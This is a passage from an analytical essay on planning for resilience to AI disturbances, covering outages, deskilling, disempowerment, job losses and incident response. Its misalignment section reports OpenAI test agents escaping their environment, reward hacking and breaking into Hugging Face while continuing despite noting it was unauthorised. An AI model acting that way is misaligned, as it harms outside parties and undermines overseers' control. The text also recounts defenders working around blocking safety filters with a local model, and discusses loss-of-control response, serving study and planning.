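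The number of suppliers can be a misleading measure of resilience, because suppliers may depend on the same company. A bank might have two AI vendors, each of which is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both rent computers from the same cloud company, and its failures cause half of each vendor's downtime, both are down at once about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. Noam recommends spreading work across several clouds and keeping data centres with separate power supplies, but expects firms to spend too little on this, because they don't bear most of the losses that an outage causes to others.

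### Institutions

A court or agency can survive for decades without doing its job. It can stay open and pay its staff while people wait three years for a decision or get a careless one. A plan to protect an agency that hears appeals about disability benefits should therefore track both how long people wait and how often a higher body overturns the agency's decisions. Waiting times alone are not enough, because an agency could clear its backlog quickly by refusing every appeal.

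AI puts pressure on such an agency because it makes appeals much quicker to write but staff still need a long time to read them. Some of the extra appeals will be good ones from people who previously lacked the confidence or the English to write one, so a rising number is not in itself a harm. The trouble starts when experienced staff have less time for each case.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, had this problem in 2025. The project had paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since 2019. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025. He blamed a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI, that volunteers had to spend time disproving. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January. Curl survived,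 and people can still report flaws, but the project withdrew an offer that had attracted skilled researchers. A court has less room to cut back because it can't lawfully stop hearing cases, so the strain is more likely to appear as delay or haste.

Institutions are also how people protect everything else. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, asked experts how people would cope with AI's growing role. The respondents favoured an "institutions-first" response over individual grit, and they worried most about the loss of human agency. They were not a random sample, and only 386 of the more than 4,000 people invited took part, so the results show the concerns of those who chose to answer.

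### Skill without the software

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal skill from influence over one's own decisions, using the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. The navigator has lost a skill but still decides where to go. A lost skill matters if someone will need it, which may be the case in medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, switching it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, could therefore compare doctors' unaided work in the three months before the tool arrived and the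 three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused without it.

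But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the tool or never see it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that people with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number per patient of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

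A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
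|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. The result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly 5 points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

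The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide to a one-day outage, when doctors still have the habits they formed with AI, and the Norwegian figures are more relevant to a hospital whose supplier goes bankrupt. The same doctors could therefore be resilient to the bankruptcy but not to the outage.

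A hospital can test its staff's skills by having them work without AI from time to time and recording the results. Liu and colleagues recommend unaided tasks for less experienced workers, to show whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

### Influence over one's own decisions

People may keep their skills and still let an AI make personal judgements for them, such as what to think of their sister. Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

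The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counts if, for example, a user keeps asking whether a boyfriend is abusive and accepts the chatbot's verdict each time. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings checked fell within one step of the human ratings. This test is lenient, because a model could rate a "moderate" case as "severe" and still pass.

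Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software, the most common use. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270, users had done something they appeared to regret, such as sending a romantic message the chatbot had written, and some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me."

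The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and tell it. But the figures are counts of conversations, not people, and cover one company's product for one week. They can't show whether the same users would have taken equally bad advice from a friend.

The most useful finding for planners is that, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that used customer satisfaction as its chatbot's performance measure could therefore see its figures improve as users handed over more of their decisions. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

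Users' reliance on the chatbot is a plausible slow variable. Conversations in which users seemed more dependent on it also showed more disempowerment potential. Single transcripts can't show whether the dependence came first or whether it builds up over months, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

### Collective control

Collective control is the hardest kind of agency to measure, and the case that AI threatens it relies more on argument than on data. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people, which is easier to overlook. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers as well as officials and soldiers, who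 might refuse an order.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and they need people less. They then have less reason to treat people well. Trouble in one system can also spread to others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of that profit on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even without an AI takeover. Two of these researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.

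Their best real-world parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil money instead of taxes and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't always prevail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues overlook how people would resist society's decline. In his view, they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed to cushion job losses, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global outcome.

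The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protest before it mattered. But they say little about the years before such a system exists. Jedlička's examples are also weaker than they look. The Luddites soon lost, and the writers had power because studios needed their scripts, which is the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. So the disagreement is largely about timing, and about whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

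In the lake model's terms, Kulveit and colleagues have described the recycling and Jedlička has described the losses, but neither has estimated how large they are. An estimate could start with the slow variable, for instance by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's work.

### When one system holds and another fails

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI has taken over much of public administration, policing and justice. Crime is down, petty corruption is rare and public services are excellent, yet citizens have hardly any influence over how the state is run. The figures that ministries normally publish would all show success. Whether such a state is resilient depends on whether the protected system is public services or citizens' collective control of the state.

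The Polish clinics may be a small, real example. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, not significantly different from the 28.4 percent they found before the clinics had it. Because the clinics were seeing more people, the number of patients in whom they found an adenoma rose from 226 to 331. A manager tracking that number would have been pleased, even though the doctors' unaided detection rate fell. The rate for all patients slipped to 24 percent, and tracking that instead might have left the manager less sure that the service was holding up.

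The reverse can also happen. When Delta's infrastructure failed in 2024, its staff still knew how to reset servers by hand, and doing so got the airline running again.

Protecting one system can harm another. Doctors keep up their unaided skill by working without AI, but the patients they see on those days may miss out on its help. In Norway, this would mainly have affected patients of the less experienced doctors, who found clearly more polyps with the tool than before. The experienced doctors found no more with it than without it. A clinic with similar results could ask its senior doctors to do most of the unaided work, with little harm to patients, and would then have doctors used to working without the software when it failed.

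## The disturbances in AI planning

A few properties of a disturbance are a much better guide to what would help than the fact that AI plays a part in it. For example, a clinic whose doctors regularly work without AI is ready for a day when the software fails. But that practice doesn't prepare the clinic for a blackmailer who uses AI to break into its patient records, or help a receptionist who has lost her job to a chatbot.

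### Properties that decide what helps

The duration of a disturbance matters because most reserves run out. A month's savings will carry a family through a two-week factory shutdown but not through ten years of falling wages.

Some disturbances are random, while others adapt to the defenses against them. A bank with two unrelated AI vendors will seldom lose both at once by chance, but a hacker who has learned to disable both can do it on the same night.

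The origin of a disturbance determines where a barrier should go. A firewall that keeps strangers out doesn't stop a payroll program that already has permission to change salaries. Reversibility determines how much of the response a plan can leave until after the disturbance. An insurer can refund stolen money, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again. Someone also has to notice a hidden disturbance before any response can start.

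The table compares misuse, displacement and misalignment with a fourth disturbance, plain failure or withdrawal. This happens when an AI service breaks down, or when its supplier closes it or refuses to serve a customer.

| | Misuse | Displacement | Misalignment | Failure or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden or sustained | Sudden for each victim, though attempts never stop | Sustained | Either | Usually sudden |
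| Random or adaptive | Adaptive | Neither, but employers respond to costs | Can be adaptive | Mostly random |
| Outside or inside | Mostly outside | Employers' own decisions | Inside, for whoever runs the AI | Inside, in a part people rely on |
| Reversible | Money sometimes, secrets never | Slowly, if at all | From easily to never | Usually, if people can still do the work |
| Visible or hidden | Often visible, but late | Visible loss, disputed cause | Often hidden | Visible, unless the answers just get worse |

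These are typical cases, and every entry has exceptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also groups risks by what makes their remedies differ. Its four groups are misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is the adversary; mistakes, which an AI makes without realising it; and structural risks, where no single agent is at fault. Displacement would fit best under structural risks, which the paper largely sets aside.

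### Misuse

In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or nearly $40,000 per complaint.

The true losses may be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams, and the FBI had confirmed AI's part in only $632 million of that. Some of the AI-assisted scams would have worked without AI, though, so the total for those scams doesn't measure the harm that AI added.

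Banks can absorb some of this by delaying large transfers, and firms by limiting what any one employee can give away. Offline copies of important files help after an attack locks or wipes a company's computers. Criminals will adapt, for example by asking for $4,900 if banks hold every transfer above $5,000, so these measures need regular review.

### Displacement

An insurer that keeps offline copies of its claims files can reopen a few days after a cyberattack, and its clerks can return to work. If the insurer has replaced the clerks with software, its files are intact, but the clerks need income and probably a different job. Unemployment insurance would help them pay the rent, but it would not recover files after an attack.

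Unemployment insurance suits some job losses better than others. In most American states it lasts at most 26 weeks, which is enough for many people to find similar work when one employer closes. If demand for the work is falling everywhere, retraining or a longer-lasting wage subsidy would be more useful.

The best-known running count of AI-related job cuts in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 cuts that employers announced in November 2026. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data. From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total.

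These figures show what employers say about their plans, which is weak evidence of what AI has done. The AI-related figure for November was more than 16 times October's, and AI can't have improved that much at office work in a month. A company may also blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are poor. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the employers' explanations, and 中财网 mentions several studies that have found no mass unemployment from AI so far. But the count also misses people who lose work to AI without being laid off, such as a translator whose clients stop calling.

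### Misalignment

An AI system rewarded in training for getting results may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The models' agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to look for them. Up to 700 agents took part, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026).

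During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and to agents that rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but the group carried on. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the case is better evidence of what capable agents can do than of how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour.

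A company that runs AI agents can limit the damage they cause by giving them few permissions, monitoring them and keeping a reliable way to stop them. Many measures against human misuse don't work against AI agents. The threat of prison deters some criminals, but an agent can't be imprisoned, though the risk of a lawsuit may deter the company that runs it. Checking customers' identities doesn't help when the problem starts in the company's own laboratory.

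### Failure and withdrawal

An AI service can also fail without an attacker or a wrong goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is studying what it calls "critical overreliance", for example on AI that manages energy grids or telephone networks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* says that reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI is lacking, so nobody can yet say how much would stop working if a big supplier failed.

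An AI service can be withdrawn from one user while it works normally for everyone else, as a small example from 2026 shows. After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

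Hugging Face had a substitute model and knew how to use it, which absorbs this kind of disturbance. It advised others to choose and check a substitute before they need one. But a spare model doesn't protect people's savings from fraud. It doesn't protect clerks' jobs either, since an office with two reliable AI systems needs clerks even less than an office with one.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Much current thinking about adapting to AI goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). They observed that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI try to control which systems companies build and who gets them, and they expected this to become harder as costs fall. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.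 Model safeguards can also fail, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" examines what society could do if an AI capability spreads. It describes a chain of five links: someone develops an AI system, the system spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Adaptation means acting on the last three links while taking the first two as given.

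Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can make this harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. If the emails arrive anyway, defence means stopping them from working, for instance by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the harm once the criminal gets in. For instance, the company might already have put false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen designs can't trust them.

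They applied the framework to three larger threats, and some of their suggestions were:

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-made media | Criminalise interference; check that social media users are human | Awareness campaigns; records of where a video came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
| Cyberterrorism against infrastructure | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers | AI that finds and patches flaws; shared warnings | Backup power; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |
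| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

The rows have little in common. For example, rerunning an election is a remedy when voters believed a fake video, but not when a power station has shut down. Bernardi and colleagues offered the examples as an aid to brainstorming and made no claims about how likely the threats were or how well the measures would work.

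The framework fits misuse best. Job displacement usually results from the use for which companies sell AI, so avoiding that use would mean giving up its benefit. That leaves mostly remedies. According to a footnote in the paper, compensation could in principle exceed lost wages and so leave people better off.

The loss-of-control example is also awkward. It starts with institutions handing over more and more decisions because AI seems to do better on average, and no one need intend any harm. One suggested defence is to invest in making AI systems act as people wish, but that changes the AI itself, and the framework elsewhere assigns such changes to the first two links. Society can adapt to a swindler's use of a model without changing the model, but this is much harder when the worry is what the AI will do by itself.

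Bernardi and colleagues also use "resilience" differently from Holling. They mean society's capacity to adapt, or its ability to keep identifying risks, finding responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. A country could be resilient by that definition and still suffer badly from the first attack of a new kind, provided it learned quickly. Bernardi's later essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, uses road safety as the model. British road deaths rose along with traffic for decades, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, but many people died before society adapted.

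### What others have added

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a country's preparedness measurable. It sorts indicators into vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (resources for the immediate response) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the risk over years). The indicators differ for each risk. Coping with cyberattacks might depend on how quickly organisations install security updates, while coping with a biological attack might depend on stocks of medicine.

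When the framework was applied to Australia, it was hard to say whether the country was doing well, because nobody has defined what level would be adequate. No cybersecurity index with usable detail was found either. So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, which mainly involve misuse, so a good score would not reflect effects on jobs.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers what to do when prevention has failed and an AI system is already operating outside human control. He distinguishes accidental events from adversarial ones. Accidental events, such as trading programs reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, call for something like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which pause all activity and then allow a quick restart. In an adversarial event, the AI is working against the people trying to stop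 it, so restarting quickly would be a mistake. He recommends increasingly severe steps that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also includes a disturbance that the others leave out, the emergency response itself. Shutting down networks or power stations to contain an AI could cut off food, water and medical care for enormous numbers of people. He therefore wants countries to prepare for the shutdown too, with sturdier food and medicine supplies. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could get through it.

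*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists societal resilience among its topics, citing Bernardi, and expects some incidents even with safeguards in place. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures are effective against AI-related harms.

### Using AI to defend against AI

Bernardi and colleagues recommend using AI to find and repair security flaws as one defence against cyberterrorism. The most advanced models are usually more capable than the ones criminals can easily get, so defenders who use them might stay ahead. This is a sensible measure against misuse, and it is also the best argument for distinguishing misuse from misalignment.

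A defending AI has to act fast to keep up with automated attacks, often without waiting for a person to approve each step. It needs permission to change software to repair flaws, and it may need permission to shut down machines to stop an intruder. These permissions make a company safer from criminals if the AI does what its owners intend, but an AI that doesn't will already have the access a criminal would need to steal.

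Suppose a water company faces a 10 percent chance each year that an attacker will cut off the supply. A defending AI lowers this to 4 percent but adds some risk of cutting off the supply itself. If the added risk is 1 percent, the total falls to about 5 percent and the company is better off, but if it is 8 percent, the total rises to about 12 percent and the company is worse off. A report that counted only attacks would show the same 60 percent improvement in both cases. A report on "resilience to AI" could easily miss the difference too if it didn't separate disruptions caused by attackers from those caused by the defending AI.

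The argument shows that the trade-off is possible but not how large it is. Hugging Face's experience suggests that it can be small. A language model that sorted security alerts helped the company notice the break-in, and other AI agents reconstructed what had happened. Most of the work Hugging Face describes is reading and sorting. An AI with permission only to read might miss an attack or mislead the staff, but it can't delete a database. Planners can therefore reduce the trade-off by limiting permissions, though this loses some speed.

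OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards reduced, so they are not an example of a defending AI that went wrong. But they used the same skills that make a model good at finding flaws for a defender. After the break-in, OpenAI offered Hugging Face access to its models to strengthen the company's defences, which may well have been useful.

The trade-off would be much harder to avoid in a worse emergency. Gruetzemacher discusses an idea from Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, for an AI that would hunt down and destroy a rogue AI. Both treat the idea as hypothetical. To be effective, the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so people would be left hoping that it was better aligned.

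Measures against misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of making AI follow human intentions plausibly do so. An AI that reliably does what its user wants will do so even when the user is a terrorist. They think that methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and that good governance would have to address much of the remaining risk. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's log are a milder example of the same problem, since a safeguard against misuse hindered people dealing with misaligned agents.

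### Measures that help whatever the cause

Some measures help whatever the cause of a disturbance. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup can do so after an attack, a deletion by an AI agent or a simple breakdown, and it can plan for this without knowing which will happen. Incident reports are similarly useful because they let organisations learn from one another's troubles, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend them generally, not just for misuse. This is a good argument against making a separate plan for each threat, since a small hospital may only be able to afford one or two measures.

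How well a backup works depends on the disturbance. A criminal who wants a ransom will look for the backups first, so at least one copy should be offline. An AI tool that has been entering wrong doses for three months will have put the errors into every recent copy, so a hospital also needs old ones. Restoring the files doesn't make stolen records private again. Hospitals also need to test restoring their backups, because they sometimes discover during an emergency that the backups don't work.

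A backup protects clerks' jobs only by helping their employer stay open. Incident reports might help a little more if they recorded layoffs, but they wouldn't replace lost wages. Measures that help "whatever the cause" therefore tend to cover misuse, misalignment and failure but not displacement, and planners who rely on them should state that limit.

### When nobody knows the cause

When Hugging Face published its account of the break-in on July 16, 2026, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used or who was behind them. It said the attack matched a scenario the security industry had long predicted, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. Most readers would have taken it for misuse. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test. The event now looked like misalignment, although what had happened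 to Hugging Face's servers was the same.

OpenAI took some time to find out that its agent was responsible, as Stimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI's own timeline lists a security alert on July 19 and the connection to Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face's public report probably made that connection easier, which is a reason to report an incident before anyone can explain it.

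If a government had assigned misuse to the police, misalignment to an AI safety agency and outages to a telecoms regulator, each office might reasonably have waited on July 16 to learn whether the case was its own. A plan sorted by effect would have started with the visible facts that an intruder had got into a company's systems and taken passwords. Hugging Face could close the security holes, rebuild the affected machines and replace the passwords without knowing the cause, because these steps were right under either explanation.

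*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports this kind of planning. It argues that harm from AI often arises in ways nobody can foresee, so developers and institutions should monitor the actual effects and be ready to respond quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by cause, but it cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many didn't fit any single category.

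The effects of a disturbance can return if nobody finds the cause. Before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents had knocked out an internal software service. The security team fixed the problems it could see, the company rebuilt the service, and testing resumed before anyone in charge understood what the agents were doing. Another team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the people leading the repair did not know what it meant. Agents were back on the internet the day the service was rebuilt, and a few days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Gruetzemacher had warned in May that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started.

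His own scheme has a related gap, because he leaves out detection and verification. The choice between restarting quickly and keeping everything shut depends on knowing whether the event is accidental or adversarial. The omission may not matter much in the mildest cases, because isolating the affected system is a sensible start either way.

It seems best to base the first response to a disturbance on its effects, and to require an explanation of its cause before resuming the activity that was under way when it began. Whether cause or effect matters more also depends on who is planning. An AI developer needs to know about causes because it can change how it trains and tests its models. A hospital usually can't do anything about the causes and has to look after its patients regardless.

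The same holds for a clerk who has lost her job. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would require someone to prove that AI was the reason, and employers' explanations are unreliable. Ordinary unemployment insurance can start paying without that proof. But by the time the payments run out, she needs to know whether the work is likely to come back, so she can decide whether to wait for it or train for something else.

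## Who benefits, who pays and who decides

Employers fund a laid-off clerk's unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, and legislators decide how many weeks the benefits last. If the benefits run out before she finds work, she and her children bear the rest of the loss. "For whom" can refer to any of these people, so a plan that mentions only the clerk leaves out most of what people will argue about.

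### Four groups behind one question

The table identifies four groups in each of two cases: the people who benefit by keeping the function, those who bear any remaining harm, those who pay for the measure, and those who choose which system to protect and from what. In the first case, a bank holds large transfers for a day to stop swindlers. In the second, which Lebel and colleagues described, a third of the Great Barrier Reef's marine park was closed to fishing.

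| | Bank transfers | Great Barrier Reef |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Customers who would have lost their savings | Tourism firms, and people who will fish there later |
| Bear the remaining harm | Customers who send a swindler less than the limit | Anyone who depends on the reef, since a fishing ban doesn't stop warm seas from bleaching coral |
| Pay | Honest customers who have to wait, such as a family buying a house | Fishers, and the taxpayers who compensated some of them |
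| Choose | The bank and its regulator | The park authority, after consulting the public |

The people who benefit and the people who bear the burden can overlap. A family that waits an extra day for its house may be protected by the same delay a year later, when a swindler calls. Disputes are harder to settle when the groups are different people. Limits on fertiliser, for example, cost farmers money and mainly help people who swim in a lake or drink from it. A farmer and a swimmer could agree on all the facts about phosphorus and still want different limits.

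Meerow and Newell recount a case from Vale's work on cities in which poor fishing villages in Sri Lanka had to move inland after the 2004 tsunami and sturdier hotels replaced them. The hotel owners gained, while the villagers lost their livelihoods. Someone assessing the resilience of the city as a whole could still count this as progress, because the new buildings would better withstand a wave. Critics cited by Cretney add that talk of resilience can shift the duty to cope onto the people who suffer the harm.

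### An average that describes nobody

*‘Constructive tensions’ in resilience research* (Wilson, 2017) argues that no human system is ever fully resilient, because some part of it, such as a group with little power, may still be vulnerable. A reasonable performance measure can hide such a group, as an invented example shows.

A city's benefits office uses an AI system to process claims and to translate for claimants who don't speak English. When the system fails, staff process claims by hand at half the usual rate for the 80 percent of claimants who speak English, and their service recovers steadily over ten days. The other 20 percent need a translator, and the office no longer employs any. Their service stops, then recovers steadily over 40 days as the office hires translators.

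When recovery is steady, the formula for lost performance comes to half the initial drop multiplied by the number of days:

English speakers: ½ × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 service-days each

Claimants who need translation: ½ × 1 × 40 = 20 service-days each

Average: (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.2 × 20) = 6 service-days

A service-day is one day's worth of normal service. In the example, most claimants lost fewer than three service-days each. The remaining fifth lost more than 18 each and bore two thirds of the total loss.

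Daily figures can mislead in the same way. On the tenth day, the English speakers have full service again, but the other claimants have only a quarter of theirs. The office as a whole is running at 85 percent, so its manager might well announce that the problem is nearly over.

The average also isn't enough to decide how to spend money on repairs. The office might have to choose between paying for overtime, which would cut the English speakers' recovery from ten days to five, and temporary translators, who would cut the other group's from 40 days to 30.

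| | Loss per English speaker | Loss per claimant who needs translation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 2.5 | 20 | 6 |
| Overtime | 1.25 | 20 | 5 |
| Temporary translators | 2.5 | 15 | 5 |

The two options are equally good on average. A manager who wants to help as many people as possible would pay for overtime, and one who cares most about the people hit hardest would hire translators. Both choices are defensible, and managers would still have to decide between them even with a more refined formula. A service-day also matters more to some people than to others. A claimant with savings can wait out a late payment that would make another claimant lose her flat.

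Reporting the loss for each group at least makes the choice visible. Planners could keep dividing people into smaller groups, but figures for very small groups vary too much to be useful. A sensible first division is between people who can use the fallback and people who can't, since that separated the two groups in the benefits office. Planners should name the groups before anything fails, as they should with the protected system.

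### Five questions and two maps of Los Angeles

Meerow and Newell expanded the three questions about resilience into five: who, what, when, where and why. "What" covers both the protected system and the disturbance. Under "who", they ask who determines what is desirable, whose resilience comes first, and whom the system includes or leaves out. "When" is about sudden or slow disturbances, short or long periods, and present or future generations. "Where" is about the system's boundary, and whether protecting one area affects the resilience of another. "Why" is about people's motives, and whether they want a particular outcome or a better way of making decisions. Meerow and Newell intend planners to work through the questions together, after agreeing on a definition of resilience and before modelling or building anything.

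To show that the answers matter, Meerow and Newell created two hypothetical plans for new green space in Los Angeles, using real flood maps and park data. Parks and rain gardens soak up storm water and give people somewhere to sit under a tree. In the first plan, a city department wants to reduce flooding, so it ranks each census tract (a small area with about 4,000 residents) by how much of it lies in a flood zone on federal maps. In the second, a charity wants fairer access to parks, so it ranks the tracts by the amount of parkland per resident within a quarter of a mile.

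Tracts with a high priority for one purpose tended to have a lower priority for the other, which Meerow and Newell took as a sign of a trade-off between places. When they combined the tracts into council districts, the correlation was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Some small areas that stood out on the tract map were also no longer visible.

However, the correlation across tracts was only −0.07, where −1 means exactly opposite priorities and 0 means no relationship. A tract's flood score accounts for about half of 1 percent of the variation in its park score. Such a weak correlation can pass a significance test only because the city has so many tracts, roughly 950 at that average size. Neighbouring tracts also tend to be alike, which makes the result look more significant than it is. The loss of significance at the district level also means little, because Los Angeles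 has only 15 council districts, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to pass the usual test.

The two priorities are more unrelated than opposed, but this still supports Meerow and Newell's main point, because if the department plants only where it floods, people without a park nearby will get one only by luck. The result is also mildly encouraging, since some tracts should rank high on both lists. Meerow and Newell suggest looking for these tracts and asking a wide range of people how much weight each purpose deserves. A planner with only the district map might miss these tracts. The exercise can't show who would have gained, because nobody built the parks, and a park at one end of a tract may not help people at the other.

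A government that wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks faces a similar choice. It could start with the hospitals that treat the most patients, or with those whose patients live hours from any other hospital. Officials could describe either plan as "making hospitals resilient", even though the two might start with mostly different hospitals.

### Who chooses what to protect

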